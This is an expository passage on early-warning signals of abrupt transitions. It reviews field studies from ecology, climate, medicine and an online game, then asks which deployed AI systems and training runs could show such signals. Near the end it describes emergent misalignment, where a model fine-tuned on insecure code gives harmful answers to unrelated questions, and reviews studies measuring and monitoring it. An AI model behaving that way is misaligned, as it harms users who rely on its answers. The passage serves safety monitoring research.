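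Michael Litzow, Franz Mueter and Daniel Urban came closer to testing prediction in a 2013 study of 14 crab and shrimp fisheries in Alaska, 12 of which had collapsed. Their indicator was the variation in catches between fishing areas. Across the 12 collapsing fisheries taken together, this variation clearly rose, and the rise was detectable one to four years before collapse. However, the trend was significant in only four of the 12 fisheries individually, and skewness gave no warning.

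The trends also differed between the fisheries that collapsed and those that did not, which makes this one of the more encouraging field studies, but only two of the fisheries did not collapse. The signal emerged only when the researchers pooled many stocks, so a manager responsible for a single stock would have had no warning in most cases.

### Ancient climate shifts and Arctic sea ice

In 2010 Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfús Johnsen challenged the evidence from ancient climate shifts, where Dakos and his colleagues had found rising autocorrelation. They argued that variance should also rise as a system approaches a bifurcation. They found no sign of an approaching bifurcation in a detailed ice-core record of the abrupt warmings during the last ice age. They concluded that chance fluctuations had probably set off those warmings, which would make them very hard to predict.

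Autocorrelation alone can mislead. In 2015 Till Wagner and Ian Eisenman simulated the loss of Arctic sea ice in a simplified climate model in which the ice disappears smoothly, without a bifurcation. The autocorrelation of the summer ice area rose anyway, while the variance fell. Autocorrelation rose because open water stores more heat than ice does, so as the ice retreats, an unusually warm or cold spell takes longer to fade.

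The linear equation used for the basic indicators can reproduce this effect if it includes a heat capacity $C$:

$$C\,\frac{d\eta}{dt} = -B\eta + \sigma\,\xi(t)$$

Here $\eta$ is the deviation in temperature and $B$ is the strength of the feedback that removes it. The recovery rate is $-B/C$, which gives

$$\rho_1 = e^{-B\Delta t/C}, \qquad V = \frac{\sigma^2}{2BC}$$

If $C$ doubles, an autocorrelation of 0.37 rises to 0.61 and the variance halves. The system recovers more slowly, but it is no closer to losing its stability because $B$ has not changed. Checking that variance also rises would prevent this false alarm, but not all false alarms. Wagner and Eisenman showed that a similar mechanism can raise both indicators when no bifurcation is physically reachable.

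Changes in the weather can also distort the indicators. The Amazon rainforest has had three once-in-a-century droughts since 2005. Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024), in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, suggest also computing the indicators for the outside driver, here rainfall. If they rise for rainfall too, the signal in the forest may only reflect the weather. This check is ambiguous in the Amazon because the forest recycles moisture and so helps produce its own rain.

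### A date for the collapse of the Atlantic overturning

The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm surface water north and returns cold water south at depth. Scientists have measured it continuously only since 2004, so researchers who want a longer record use sea-surface temperatures in the northern Atlantic as a proxy. In 2023 Peter Ditlevsen and Susanne Ditlevsen analysed a proxy record from 1870 to 2020 and found rising variance and autocorrelation. They estimated that the circulation would collapse around the middle of this century, with a 95% range from 2025 to 2095.

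Their method is a more elaborate version of Wissel's extrapolation. They assumed that the circulation is approaching a fold bifurcation and that the control parameter has moved towards it at a constant speed since the 1920s, so the square of the recovery rate should fall to zero in a straight line. They also allowed for noise that tips the system slightly earlier.

A modest error in the measured slowing can move the projected date by centuries, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the recovery rate fell by 40% between 1920 and 2020. Its square is then 36% of the original value, and a straight line through the two squared values reaches zero in about 2076. If the true fall was 20%, the date is 2198, and if it was 10%, the date is 2446.

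Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues argued in 2024 that the uncertainties are too large to predict when the circulation will tip, an objection that applies even if a tipping point is approaching. They questioned whether past trends will continue and whether surface temperature in one region represents the whole circulation. They also pointed out that the early record comes from few measurements, and that filling the gaps changes the statistics the method depends on. When they applied the extrapolation to different proxies and datasets, the estimated tipping date ranged from 2050 to 8065.

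Two studies from 2025 used climate models to examine whether the circulation can collapse. Jonathan Baker and colleagues applied extreme warming or large amounts of fresh water in 34 models. The circulation weakened but did not stop completely, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface. Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues examined simulations that continued beyond 2100. In every model with high emissions, the circulation became very weak and shallow after deep winter mixing in the northern seas had collapsed around the middle of this century. The results conflict less than they appear to, partly because the studies differ on how weak a current must be to count as collapsed. Neither study supports the specific dates in the 2023 forecast.

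### Ten beehives in Italy

A bee colony can die within a season, and a cheap sensor can record hive temperature every few minutes. Researchers had therefore proposed monitoring hive temperature for critical slowing down. Proverbio and colleagues tested the idea in November 2026, first checking whether theory predicts any signal.

The simplest of their three colony models follows the number of bees working in the hive, $H$, and the number out foraging, $F$:

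$$\frac{dH}{dt} = L\,\frac{H+F}{w+H+F} - R, \qquad \frac{dF}{dt} = R - mF, \qquad R = H\left(\alpha - \sigma\,\frac{F}{H+F}\right)$$

The first term is the supply of new bees, which approaches the queen's laying rate $L$ in a large colony and equals $L/2$ when the colony has $w$ bees. $R$ is the rate at which hive bees become foragers, and it falls when there are already many foragers. Foragers die at rate $m$, the control parameter. With the paper's values, the stable colony has about 7,400 bees at $m = 0.25$ per day, 3,300 at $m = 0.30$ and 260 at $m = 0.35$. It dies out at about $m = 0.355$. This is a transcritical bifurcation, so theory predicts slowing, but the colony also shrinks visibly before it dies out. The other two models, which add food stores and deaths among young bees, behave similarly.

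Proverbio and colleagues then simulated the colony with noise at ten death rates and looked for a trend across the ten. With a year of data at each rate, neither variance nor autocorrelation gave a lasting significant signal, however often they sampled. The signals became significant only with about 1,600 days (more than four years) of data at each rate. A real colony goes through several winters in that time, and one infested with mites can collapse within one or two years.

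The field data came from two groups of five hives in northern Italy, 4 kilometres apart, in 2018. Researchers left one group untreated against *Varroa*, a parasitic mite, and treated the other. All five treated colonies survived the winter, and four of the five infested ones died. A probe in the centre of each hive recorded the temperature every 20 minutes from August to November. Proverbio and colleagues computed the indicators using only the data available up to each date, as a beekeeper would have to, and measured how well their trends separated the two groups:

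| Indicator | AUC, daily averages | AUC, readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Daily minimum temperature | – | 0.48 |
| Balance of slow and fast fluctuations | – | 0.50 |

Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the infested hives, as theory predicts, but they also rose in healthy hives. A fall in the mean was the best warning sign. The ranking of the indicators is uncertain because there were so few hives. With five hives in each group, random ranking would give an AUC of 0.32 or lower, or 0.68 or higher, about 42% of the time. The data don't support relying on variance or autocorrelation, and they only weakly support preferring the mean.

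The mean would also have made a poor alarm. Proverbio and colleagues chose the threshold that best separated these same hives and required the trend to stay above it for five days. With daily data, the alarm sounded in all five healthy hives and three of the five infested hives. With 20-minute data, it sounded in all ten. Proverbio and colleagues suggest that an imperfect alert a month early could still help a beekeeper, but this alarm would not have shown which hives to treat.

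Several things may have weakened the signals. Bees keep the centre of the hive near 35 °C in summer, so the temperature in some hives held steady while the colony shrank. In others it fell while the colony was stable or growing. The temperature changed abruptly in all ten hives, mostly around mid-October, which suggests a strong seasonal influence. The standard formulas assume white noise, but the fluctuations were strongly correlated in time. Mite infestations may also have worsened too quickly for the colonies to keep up.

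### Epileptic seizures

Outside ecology, researchers have looked for slowing in the brain, where one patient can have many seizures and long stretches without any. Wilkat, Rings and Lehnertz (2019), in *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures*, analysed recordings from electrodes inside the skulls of 28 patients, covering 105 seizures and about 1,650 brain sites. At each site, they compared variance and autocorrelation in the four hours before a seizure with those at other times. They repeated the comparison with shuffled seizure times to see how large a difference chance could produce.

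About one site in seven passed this test, and at most of those sites the indicators fell before seizures instead of rising. Only two or three patients showed slowing, at 1% to 2% of their sites. Both indicators also followed a strong daily rhythm, probably because of sleep, and this rhythm could produce a rise or hide one.

In 2020 Matias Maturana and colleagues reported the opposite result. Their recordings came from only 14 patients but ran for months or years, whereas those used by Wilkat and colleagues averaged about three days per patient. Signs of slowing rose and fell in cycles lasting hours to days. These cycles, combined with brief bursts of abnormal brain activity, were associated with seizure risk.

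The length of the recordings may explain much of the disagreement. Three days are too short to reveal a cycle of several days, and a rise during the last four hours before a seizure differs from a high level throughout a risky day. The longer study is therefore better evidence that the indicators can help forecast periods of higher seizure risk than that they can warn of a particular seizure.

### Pixel drawings on Reddit

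In 2022 Reddit ran r/place, a game in which users drew on a shared canvas by changing one pixel at a time, usually waiting five minutes between changes. More than ten million people took part over three and a half days. Communities built and defended thousands of drawings, and rivals sometimes overran one within minutes. *Interpretable Early Warnings using Machine Learning in an Online Game-experiment* (Falmagne, Stephenson and Levin, 2025) treats each drawing as a separate system. It defines a transition as the moment when more than 35% of a drawing's pixels differed from its usual image and that share was at least six times its average over the previous three hours.

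Falmagne and colleagues trained a machine-learning model to predict how soon a drawing would undergo a transition, using 172 measurements of its recent history. These included variance, autocorrelation, the number of active users, the complexity of the image and the success of earlier attacks. The model detected half of the transitions due within 20 minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 3.7%. Its AUC was 0.83 for that period and 0.69 for transitions due within six hours. It did far better than variance, the best of the standard indicators. Its performance fell only slightly when they trained it on the 2022 game and tested it on the 2023 one.

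The 3.7% false-alarm rate applies to each five-minute step. A drawing that is safe all day passes through 288 steps, so it would set off about 11 false alarms, many of them probably in clusters. A version that paused after each alarm was less accurate. For 27% of the transitions, the model did no better than guessing even at 20 minutes.

Falmagne and colleagues also found that an early version of the model relied on a side effect of their definition. A drawing could meet the six-fold condition only if it had been quiet beforehand, so the model learned to treat quiet periods as a warning. They corrected this by excluding every moment that did not follow a quiet period. In the final model, slowing shortly before a transition was only one of 12 warning patterns, so watching for slowing alone would have missed most of what the model used. Another pattern was faster recovery some time earlier.

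### Why most published studies report success

Dakos and colleagues' 2024 review collected 229 papers that applied early-warning indicators to real data. About 68% reported that the indicators worked and 3% that they failed, while the rest were mixed or inconclusive. The reviewers advise caution about the 68% figure because most of the papers analysed a known shift in hindsight and journals are more likely to publish positive results. Many others studied simple systems or used controlled laboratory conditions.

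Analysts working in hindsight can choose analysis settings that show a trend, and they risk the prosecutor's fallacy. The lake, hive and seizure studies that also examined periods or systems without a shift found the same trends were common in those too.

The two clearest successes, in the Alaskan fisheries and on r/place, drew on many cases from one kind of system rather than on a single record and a general theory. Litzow and colleagues pooled a dozen collapses, and Falmagne and colleagues had thousands of drawings to learn from. Where no such collection exists, the beehive results suggest that the plain average is worth trying first, because a population that is dying out usually shrinks, and counting it takes less data than estimating how its fluctuations change.

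## Which deployed AI systems have the dynamics the indicators need

Variance and autocorrelation can warn of a shift only in systems where the effects of a disturbance persist, as stirred-up sediment does in a lake. Many deployed AI systems carry nothing over from one request to the next, so these indicators can't warn of a shift in them.

### A frozen model answering separate requests

When a frozen model sorts a company's emails one at a time, a garbled email may get the wrong label, but it doesn't change how the model handles the next one. The disturbance ends with the request, so there is no recovery that could slow down, however poor the model's answers become.

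Errors can still come in runs, because hard inputs do. Suppose a model handles 1,000 emails a day and gets 5% of them wrong on average. As the mix of easy and hard emails changes, the underlying error rate varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points and a day-to-day autocorrelation of 0.8. Chance adds variation that is independent each day, which lowers the autocorrelation of the measured daily error rate to 0.28. Without any change to the model, that autocorrelation rises to 0.66 and the variance almost quadruples if the standard deviation of the underlying rate grows to 1.5 points. If the standard deviation stays at 0.5 points but traffic grows to 10,000 emails a day, the autocorrelation rises to 0.67 because chance has less effect on the daily rate.

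Variance can also mislead, for a simpler reason. If each error is scored as 1 and each correct answer as 0, the variance of the scores at an error rate of $p$ is $p(1-p)$. If the error rate drifts from 5% to 20%, the variance rises more than threefold, from 0.0475 to 0.16, even without any slowing. This increase adds no information beyond the error rate itself. An analyst who wants to use the variance should first subtract the part that the error rate explains. The obvious explanation for any remainder is the traffic.

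A frozen language model carries state within a single response, because it writes the text in small pieces and reads what it has already written. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) study responses that fall into a repetition loop in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*. The loop begins at an identifiable point and runs until the response reaches its length limit, and they score alarms raised before that point separately from alarms raised after it. This state does not carry over to the next request, so a loop in one response does not make a loop in the next more likely.

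### Systems that carry state

Other systems do carry state from one step to the next. For each one, the table shows what could serve as a restoring force and a control parameter, and whether the parameter changes slowly, as the theory requires.

| System | What carries over | Restoring force | Control parameter | How the parameter moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model, separate requests | Nothing | None | None | – |
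| Long conversation | The text so far | Reminders, corrections | Build-up of conflicting instructions | Gradually, until the conversation ends |
| Agent with memory | Stored notes | Checks that remove errors | Rate of checking | Gradually or in steps |
| Model retrained on recent data | The model and the behaviour it has shaped | Outcomes that do not depend on the model | Strength of feedback | Gradually as people come to rely on it |
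| Several models learning at once | All their current predictions | Cautious updates | Size of updates, number of models | Gradually or in steps |
| Recommender | Users' opinions and interests | Users' own tastes, random exploration | Strength of recommendations, amount of exploration | Mostly in steps |
| Model trained on its own output | The mix of outputs | Real data | Share of model-generated data | In steps, once per training run |

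A new release can change any of these parameters in a single step, so no trend can build up beforehand, even in a system that would otherwise satisfy the theory.

### Long conversations and agents with memory

In a long conversation, a model may gradually stop following the user's original instructions. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, measured this drift as the divergence $D$ between the word probabilities of a test model and those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, at each turn. They then fitted a straight line to the change from one turn to the next:

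$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b\,D_t + \text{noise}$$

If $b$ is negative, a large divergence tends to shrink, which Dongre and colleagues interpret as a restoring force. When the models were not reminded of the goal, $b$ was −0.96 for GPT-4.1, −1.05 for a large Llama model and −1.43 for a small one.

However, a slope of −1 can also arise by chance. If each turn's divergence were drawn independently from the same distribution, a lower value would usually follow a high one even with nothing pulling it down. The share of a deviation that survives to the next turn is $1 + b$, which is 0.04, −0.05 and −0.43 for the three models. The data therefore support the finding that divergence stays bounded, but they show little sign of a lingering disturbance whose recovery could slow. The estimates are rough because each conversation had only eight turns. With reminders, the small model's slope was −2.44. Taken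 literally, each deviation would return 1.44 times as large in the opposite direction, making the conversation unstable.

The same experiment does contain a plausible control parameter, the degree of conflict between users' requests and the original instructions. This conflict increased over the conversation, for instance when users asked for personal anecdotes in a formal academic summary. But eight turns are too few to compute an indicator in a moving window, let alone its trend.

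An agent that keeps notes for months would give a longer record. Suppose checks remove a tenth of its wrong notes each day, so 90% of any excess remains the next day. If checking becomes half as effective, 95% remains, and the day-to-day autocorrelation rises from 0.90 to 0.95. The average number of wrong notes also doubles, which is much easier to notice. If nothing corrects the notes, errors accumulate and there is no stable state. The variance grows and the autocorrelation stays close to 1, although no bifurcation is near.

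### Models retrained on the data they influence

A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative because they influence the outcomes they predict. When the bank retrains its model on those outcomes, the old model affects the new one through the data.

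Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives a simple version of this loop. A video platform predicts how long people will watch each video and displays the videos with high predictions more prominently, which increases their watch time. If $f_t$ is the prediction at round $t$, retraining gives

$$f_{t+1} = \frac{s + \beta f_t}{1+\delta}$$

Here $s$ is the part of watch time that does not depend on the platform's prediction, such as the effect of the video's quality, $\beta$ is the strength of the feedback, and $\delta$ is a penalty that developers can add in training to keep predictions small. Each round multiplies any deviation from the stable prediction by $\beta/(1+\delta)$.

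Without the penalty, a deviation takes one round to halve when $\beta = 0.5$ and almost seven when $\beta = 0.9$. At $\beta = 1$ it no longer shrinks. This lengthening recovery is critical slowing down. Feedback could plausibly strengthen slowly as users come to rely on recommendations. This system fits the theory better than any other in the table.

The average prediction would still give a clearer warning than the fluctuations. The stable prediction is $s/(1-\beta)$, so it rises fivefold as $\beta$ goes from 0.5 to 0.9, while the standard deviation of the fluctuations around it only doubles if the noise is constant. The model also has no alternative state to jump to, and predictions keep growing once $\beta$ reaches 1.

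Feedback can also be negative. If an app predicts a road will be clear, drivers crowd onto it and make the prediction wrong. With $\beta = -0.9$, a prediction that is too high in one round is too low in the next. The variance is as large as at $\beta = 0.9$, but the autocorrelation is −0.9 and falls towards −1 as the loop becomes unstable, so an analyst waiting for it to rise would get no warning.

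Hardt also describes a feedback loop that converges more slowly as the feedback strengthens but has no threshold. If only the ranking of videos matters, the platform can rescale its predictions to the same overall size after every round. The ranking then converges to the one that quality alone would give, however strong the positive feedback. Near that ranking, the share of the error left after each round is about $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the quality signal and $\beta$ is the strength of the feedback. With $\alpha = 1$, that share is 0.5 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.9 at $\beta = 9$, but it never reaches 1, so rising autocorrelation would be a false alarm.

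These results rest on simple responses to the model's predictions. For more general responses, Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if $\varepsilon L/\gamma$ is below 1, where $\varepsilon$ is how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, $L$ limits how fast the slope of the training loss can change, and $\gamma$ is the loss's minimum curvature. They also construct cases in which retraining never converges once the ratio reaches 1. But the ratio is a worst-case bound, so a system can be far more stable than it suggests, and the training losses of large neural networks generally lack the curvature that the proof needs. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) weakens this requirement by allowing the stable outcome to be a mixture of models, so there may be no single model for the system to return to.

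When several models learn from outcomes that they all influence, adding more of them can make the system unstable. Suppose that each of $n$ forecasting programs corrects a tenth of an error they all share. After one round, $1 - 0.1n$ of the error is left, which is 0.9 for one program, zero for ten and −0.9 for nineteen. With more than twenty, the error grows every round. As programs join, recovery first becomes faster and then turns into overshooting, so the autocorrelation falls all the way to the threshold of twenty programs. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, prove that competing predictors can go from stability to instability and then to chaos if their updates are too large. A chaotic system never settles, so it does not jump to a new resting state.

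### Recommenders that shape their users

*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) models users, content creators and the recommender as one coupled system, in which each has its own state and responds to the others. Many of the loops between them amplify disturbances. For instance, if the recommender is less accurate for one group, that group uses it less, so it collects less data about them and its recommendations for them get worse. A loop like this has a stable regime only if something else opposes it.

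In some models of recommender systems, nothing opposes the feedback loop strongly enough to stop a user's interests from drifting to extremes. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) treats those interests as the state and gives conditions under which they drift this way. Showing random items and steadily adding new ones slows the drift. The paper also notes that interests are hidden, so an analyst needs a proxy such as clicks. Clicks also depend on what the platform shows.

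Other models do contain bifurcations. In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), a user's preferences have a single equilibrium if the system recommends items almost at random, and many if it strongly favours the items that it expects the user to like. Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026), in *On personal recommendations in social networks*, go further and prove that a fold bifurcation occurs in their model. When all users share the opinion $x$, it reduces to

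$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + (1-a)\,u\,e^{-k(u - x_t)^2}$$

The platform recommends the opinion $u$ to everyone, and $a$ is the weight that users give to one another's opinions. Because of the exponential term, users mostly ignore recommendations far from their own opinions, especially when $k$ is large.

With $k = 4$, the fold is at $u \approx 0.78$. Below the fold, users always end up agreeing with the platform. Above it, a second stable state appears in which users mostly ignore the platform. A stronger recommendation can therefore move users much less. Users who start with a neutral opinion of 0 move to 0.7 if the platform recommends 0.7, but only to about 0.05 if it recommends 0.9.

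Whether slowing appears depends on the direction in which $u$ changes. Let $a = 0.5$ and suppose the platform gradually raises $u$ from 0.4 to 0.9. Users who already agree follow along, and half of any deviation remains after each step, even as $u$ passes the fold. Now suppose users are stuck near 0.05 and the platform gradually lowers $u$ from 0.9. The share of a deviation that remains after each step rises from 0.67 to 0.87 at $u = 0.8$ and reaches 1 at the fold, where opinion swings to the platform's view. An indicator could warn of that swing, but not of the second state's appearance as $u$ rises. Grünter and colleagues tested the model only in simulations. A real platform could change its recommendations overnight rather than gradually.

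### Models trained on their own output

A developer may train each new language model partly on synthetic data, meaning text that earlier models generated. If too much of the data is synthetic, the models may lose variety and quality, which researchers call model collapse.

Hardt's analysis of this loop is short. Let $P^*$ be the distribution of real text, $P_t$ the current model's distribution and $q$ the synthetic share of the next training set. If the next model reproduces its training data exactly,

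$$P_{t+1} - P^* = q\,(P_t - P^*)$$

Real data provides the restoring force that reduces the model's error in each round. If a fraction $q$ of the data is synthetic, the same fraction of any error remains after a round, so half remains when half the data is synthetic and 99% remains when 99% is. Recovery becomes very slow as $q$ approaches 1, but there is no threshold below 1 at which the model collapses, and at $q = 1$ it stops changing. An alarm based on slowing would therefore sound while the model was still improving.

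The equation assumes unlimited data, so it leaves out sampling errors, which can make a real model lose rare words and ideas. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (2023) allows for imperfect models and proves that retraining is stable if the first model is good enough and developers keep enough real data. These conditions are sufficient, so a model that doesn't meet them will not necessarily collapse.

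### The claim that collapse comes without warning

Truong and Truong (2025), in *Entropy Collapse*, claim that a large class of "intelligent systems" collapses too abruptly for any early warning. Entropy here measures how evenly a system spreads its probability over possible outputs. They assume that the system starts with some variety, that feedback reinforces whatever is already common, and that the supply of novelty is limited. Their main results also require a specific equation. With $q$ again as the share of data that the system generates itself, it is

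$$P_{t+1}(s) = q\,\frac{P_t(s)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{s'} P_t(s')^{\alpha}} + \frac{1-q}{N}$$

Raising probabilities to a power $\alpha$ above 1 makes common outputs more common. The last term spreads the outside data evenly over all $N$ possible outputs.

Truong and Truong prove that an even spread of outputs is stable only while $\alpha$ is below $1/q$. In their main example, with 50 outputs and $q = 0.997$, the threshold is 1.003. At that threshold, the system can jump from an even spread, with 2% for each output, to a state in which one output has 82%. They call this a first-order transition and conclude that variance and autocorrelation give no advance warning.

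A discontinuous jump does not rule out slowing, as the fold bifurcation shows, and Truong and Truong's proof implies that slowing occurs here. They find the threshold by calculating the fraction of a small deviation from the even spread that remains after one step. This fraction is $q\alpha$, which is 0.50 at $\alpha = 0.5$, 0.90 at $\alpha = 0.9$ and 0.99 at $\alpha = 0.99$. With small, constant noise, the variance rises about 29-fold over that range. Entropy would also show the slowing, because its average shortfall from the maximum is proportional to this variance. Both indicators remain finite until the threshold, as Truong and Truong say, but this is true before any bifurcation and does not prevent them from rising.

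They could instead argue that chance tips the system early. They say that the even spread is the only stable state below the threshold, but they also report two stable states just below it, and the equation supports the second statement. At $\alpha = 1.002$, a collapsed state with 69% on one output already exists, and a fluctuation that lifts one output from 2% to about 5% is enough to reach it. But the collapsed state appears only at $\alpha \approx 1.0013$, when 99.8% of a deviation already remains after each step. If $\alpha$ rises slowly, the indicators can rise well before any collapse is possible.

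The equation also describes few real systems. For a model that trains on its own output, $\alpha$ is $1/T$, where $T$ is the sampling temperature, and values of $T$ below 1 favour likely outputs. At $T = 1$ the equation becomes Hardt's, with an even spread in place of real text, and nothing collapses. At $T = 0.9$, collapse requires more than 90% synthetic data. The equation treats outside data as an even spread over all possible words, which real data is not, and leaves out the prompt, which affects a language model's output. Truong and Truong acknowledge that their exact results hold only for this family of equations. In their experiments, a small neural network with a vocabulary of 50 collapsed at values of $\alpha$ about 15% above the predicted threshold, a gap they closed with a fitted correction.

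An operator might still get no warning, because a developer can change the temperature setting in one step. Lowering it from 1 to 0.8, for example, immediately moves $\alpha$ from 1 to 1.25.

A very different proposal holds that language models always operate near a phase transition. It borrows from the critical brain hypothesis in neuroscience, which holds that brains operate close to a continuous transition between order and disorder, where small inputs have large effects. Supporters point out that some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow, and that a single prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour. This is still an analogy, because a large response to a prompt is not the same as slow recovery from a disturbance, and some of the other evidence comes from training, when the weights are still changing. Even if the proposal were right, it would not help an operator much, because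 healthy models would always recover slowly and slow recovery could not single out a model in danger.

### Which quantity to measure

Ecologists can track the state of a lake by measuring how cloudy the water is. Lun Wang, who has worked on Google DeepMind's Gemini models, writes in the essay *Your Evals Will Break and You Won't See It Coming* that nobody knows the equivalent summary quantity, which physicists call an order parameter, for a deployed model. Without one, an analyst can compute variance and autocorrelation for hundreds of measurements, but some of these statistics will rise by chance.

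The candidate measures so far all have gaps. Entropy misses any change that leaves the overall spread the same. If a model gives the right answer 90% of the time and a single wrong answer 10% of the time, and those frequencies then swap, its entropy does not change. The divergence that Dongre and colleagues use depends on the choice of reference model and cannot distinguish a harmful difference from a harmless one. For models trained on their own output, *SIGMA* (2026) proposes spectral measures, which summarise how many independent directions the data vary in. It flags "early collapse" when the spectrum has already contracted sharply, so it is closer to a change detector than an early warning.

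For retrained models, Hardt shows that three successive models are enough to measure the strength of the feedback directly. Suppose a platform predicts 10 minutes of watch time for a video, then 12 minutes after retraining, then 13.6 after retraining again. The second change is 0.8 times the first, so $\beta$ is 0.8 if there is no penalty, and the prediction will settle at 20 minutes. An operator could track this ratio from release to release instead of inferring it from fluctuations. However, the ratio measures $\beta$ only if nothing else changes between rounds, such as the videos' appeal or the users' response.

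## Experiments on neural networks in training

A model in training carries its weights from one step to the next, so the effects of a disturbance can persist and recovery can slow down, whereas a frozen model has no such recovery. The same is true of a deployed system that keeps learning, such as a spam filter updated every night with the day's messages. Researchers have come closest to testing critical slowing down in neural networks by studying training, where they can repeat a run many times, record it at every step and check afterwards when the model's behaviour changed.

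### Why losses may move together before a change

During training, an algorithm called the optimizer adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are. Each step uses a small batch of examples. Different batches push the weights in slightly different directions, and this variation acts as noise.

Suppose that, along one direction, the weights lie near the bottom of a valley in the loss with curvature $h$. If $w$ is the deviation from the bottom and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, then

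$$w_{t+1} = (1 - \eta h)\,w_t + \text{noise}$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, 90% of a deviation remains after one step when $h = 1$, and 99% remains when $h = 0.1$. If the noise is the same, the variance of $w$ is almost ten times as large in the flatter valley.

A deviation $w$ from the bottom of the valley changes the loss on example $i$ by about $g_i w$, where $g_i$ is the slope of that example's loss. As the valley flattens and deviations grow, the losses on many examples swing more widely at the same time, some rising while others fall. The average loss may barely change, because the slopes of the training examples cancel at the bottom of the valley and wide swings in a flat valley raise the average by about as much as narrow swings in a steep one.

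Max Hennick and Guillaume Corlouer make a more general argument in *From density matrices to phase transitions in deep learning* (2026). A new ability affects many examples at once, whereas memorising an answer affects only one. Before the ability works, the optimizer has to find a direction in the weights that matters for all these examples and move some way along it. During that period, the losses on these examples should fluctuate together, even before they fall noticeably.

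### Spectral heat capacity

To look for this, Hennick and Corlouer choose a probe set, a fixed collection of examples to follow. At regular intervals they record the model's loss on each one, and they keep the most recent values in a sliding window. From the window they compute a covariance matrix, which shows how strongly each pair of losses moves together. Each eigenvalue $c_k$ of this matrix is the variance of one independent pattern of fluctuation. Two numbers summarise the $n$ eigenvalues:

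$$\text{spectral heat capacity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k (c_k - \bar{c})^2, \qquad \text{participation ratio} = \frac{\left(\sum_k c_k\right)^2}{\sum_k c_k^2}$$

The spectral heat capacity is the variance of the eigenvalues, and it rises when one pattern comes to dominate. The participation ratio is roughly the number of patterns involved. A made-up probe set of four examples shows how they behave:

| Fluctuations of the four losses | Eigenvalues | Spectral heat capacity | Participation ratio |
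|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, each with variance 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Correlation of 0.8 between every pair | 3.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| The same correlation, swings twice as wide | 13.6, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 30.7 | 1.4 |
| Independent, but all four losses fall steadily by 4 standard deviations | 6.3, 1, 1, 1 | 5.3 | 2.0 |

The second row is the signal that the theory predicts. A higher learning rate could produce the third without changing how the losses are related. In the last row, the model is learning something gradually. Subtracting the trend first, as ecologists do, should prevent most false alarms of this kind.

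Hennick and Corlouer use the spectral heat capacity as the warning and the participation ratio to describe the transition. If the spectral heat capacity rises first, one direction leads and others follow. If the participation ratio rises first, several directions loosen together before one leads. The method takes little compute because it needs only the losses on the probe set.

### Four known transitions

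Hennick and Corlouer tested the method on four kinds of abrupt change:

- **Deep linear networks** have layers that only multiply their input by matrices, which makes them simple enough for detailed theory. They learn in steps separated by plateaus.
- **Induction heads** are parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. They form abruptly during training.
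- **Grokking** is a delayed jump in performance. A network first memorises its training examples and fails on new ones, then much later begins to get the new ones right.
- **Emergent misalignment** is a side effect of fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow task. A model trained to write insecure code, for instance, may start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions.

The spectral heat capacity rose before the change in all four settings, with little or no tuning. In the deep linear networks, the losses began to fluctuate together before the network had strengthened the direction it had just found.

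Hennick and Corlouer knew that each transition was coming, so their tests give no false-alarm rate. They warn that no method of this type can detect a change that does not show up in the probe set. A probe set of only arithmetic, for example, will not reveal a change in medical advice. A small random sample is enough for simple tasks, but someone monitoring a large model has to decide in advance which behaviours to watch.

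Emergent misalignment would be a good setting for measuring false alarms, because it often fails to appear. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, twice each with different random seeds, and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Only seven of the 24 insecure-code runs became misaligned. The other 17 could serve as controls for measuring how often spectral heat capacity gives a false alarm.

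The same experiment shows that there may be little time for a warning. On average, a model had learned 93% of the coding task at the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. But fine-tuning took only about 40 steps, and in one run of DeepSeek-V3.1 the answers deteriorated sharply after step 8, which leaves very little data for a sliding window. Schreiber and Goldstein instead tested the models' answers at each checkpoint and afterwards picked the last safe checkpoint, which requires no forecast.

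### Signals before grokking

Researchers can produce grokking in tiny networks with little compute, so it has the most replicated tests. In a standard task, a network learns to add two numbers from 0 to 96 and give the remainder after division by 97. It trains on some of the 9,409 possible pairs, and researchers test it on the rest.

*ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) grouped the held-out pairs by their correct answer and measured how far apart these groups lay in the network's internal representation, relative to the spread within each group. It raised an alarm when this ratio reached 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. In eight runs on multiplication, the alarm came 500 to 1,300 steps before accuracy on held-out pairs passed 95%, which happened between steps 4,200 and 5,900. An alarm based on the size of the weights came too late in every run.

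The lead time depended on how much data the network had. In single runs on the same task, the alarm came 3,400 steps early when the network trained on 20% of the pairs, 500 steps late with 40%, and with no lead time with 50%. The alarm also poorly predicted how soon the change would be complete, since accuracy 200 steps later ranged from 7% to 99%. The groups separate because the network is already reorganising, so this signal detects a change in progress. Golwala did not test a task on which the network never groks.

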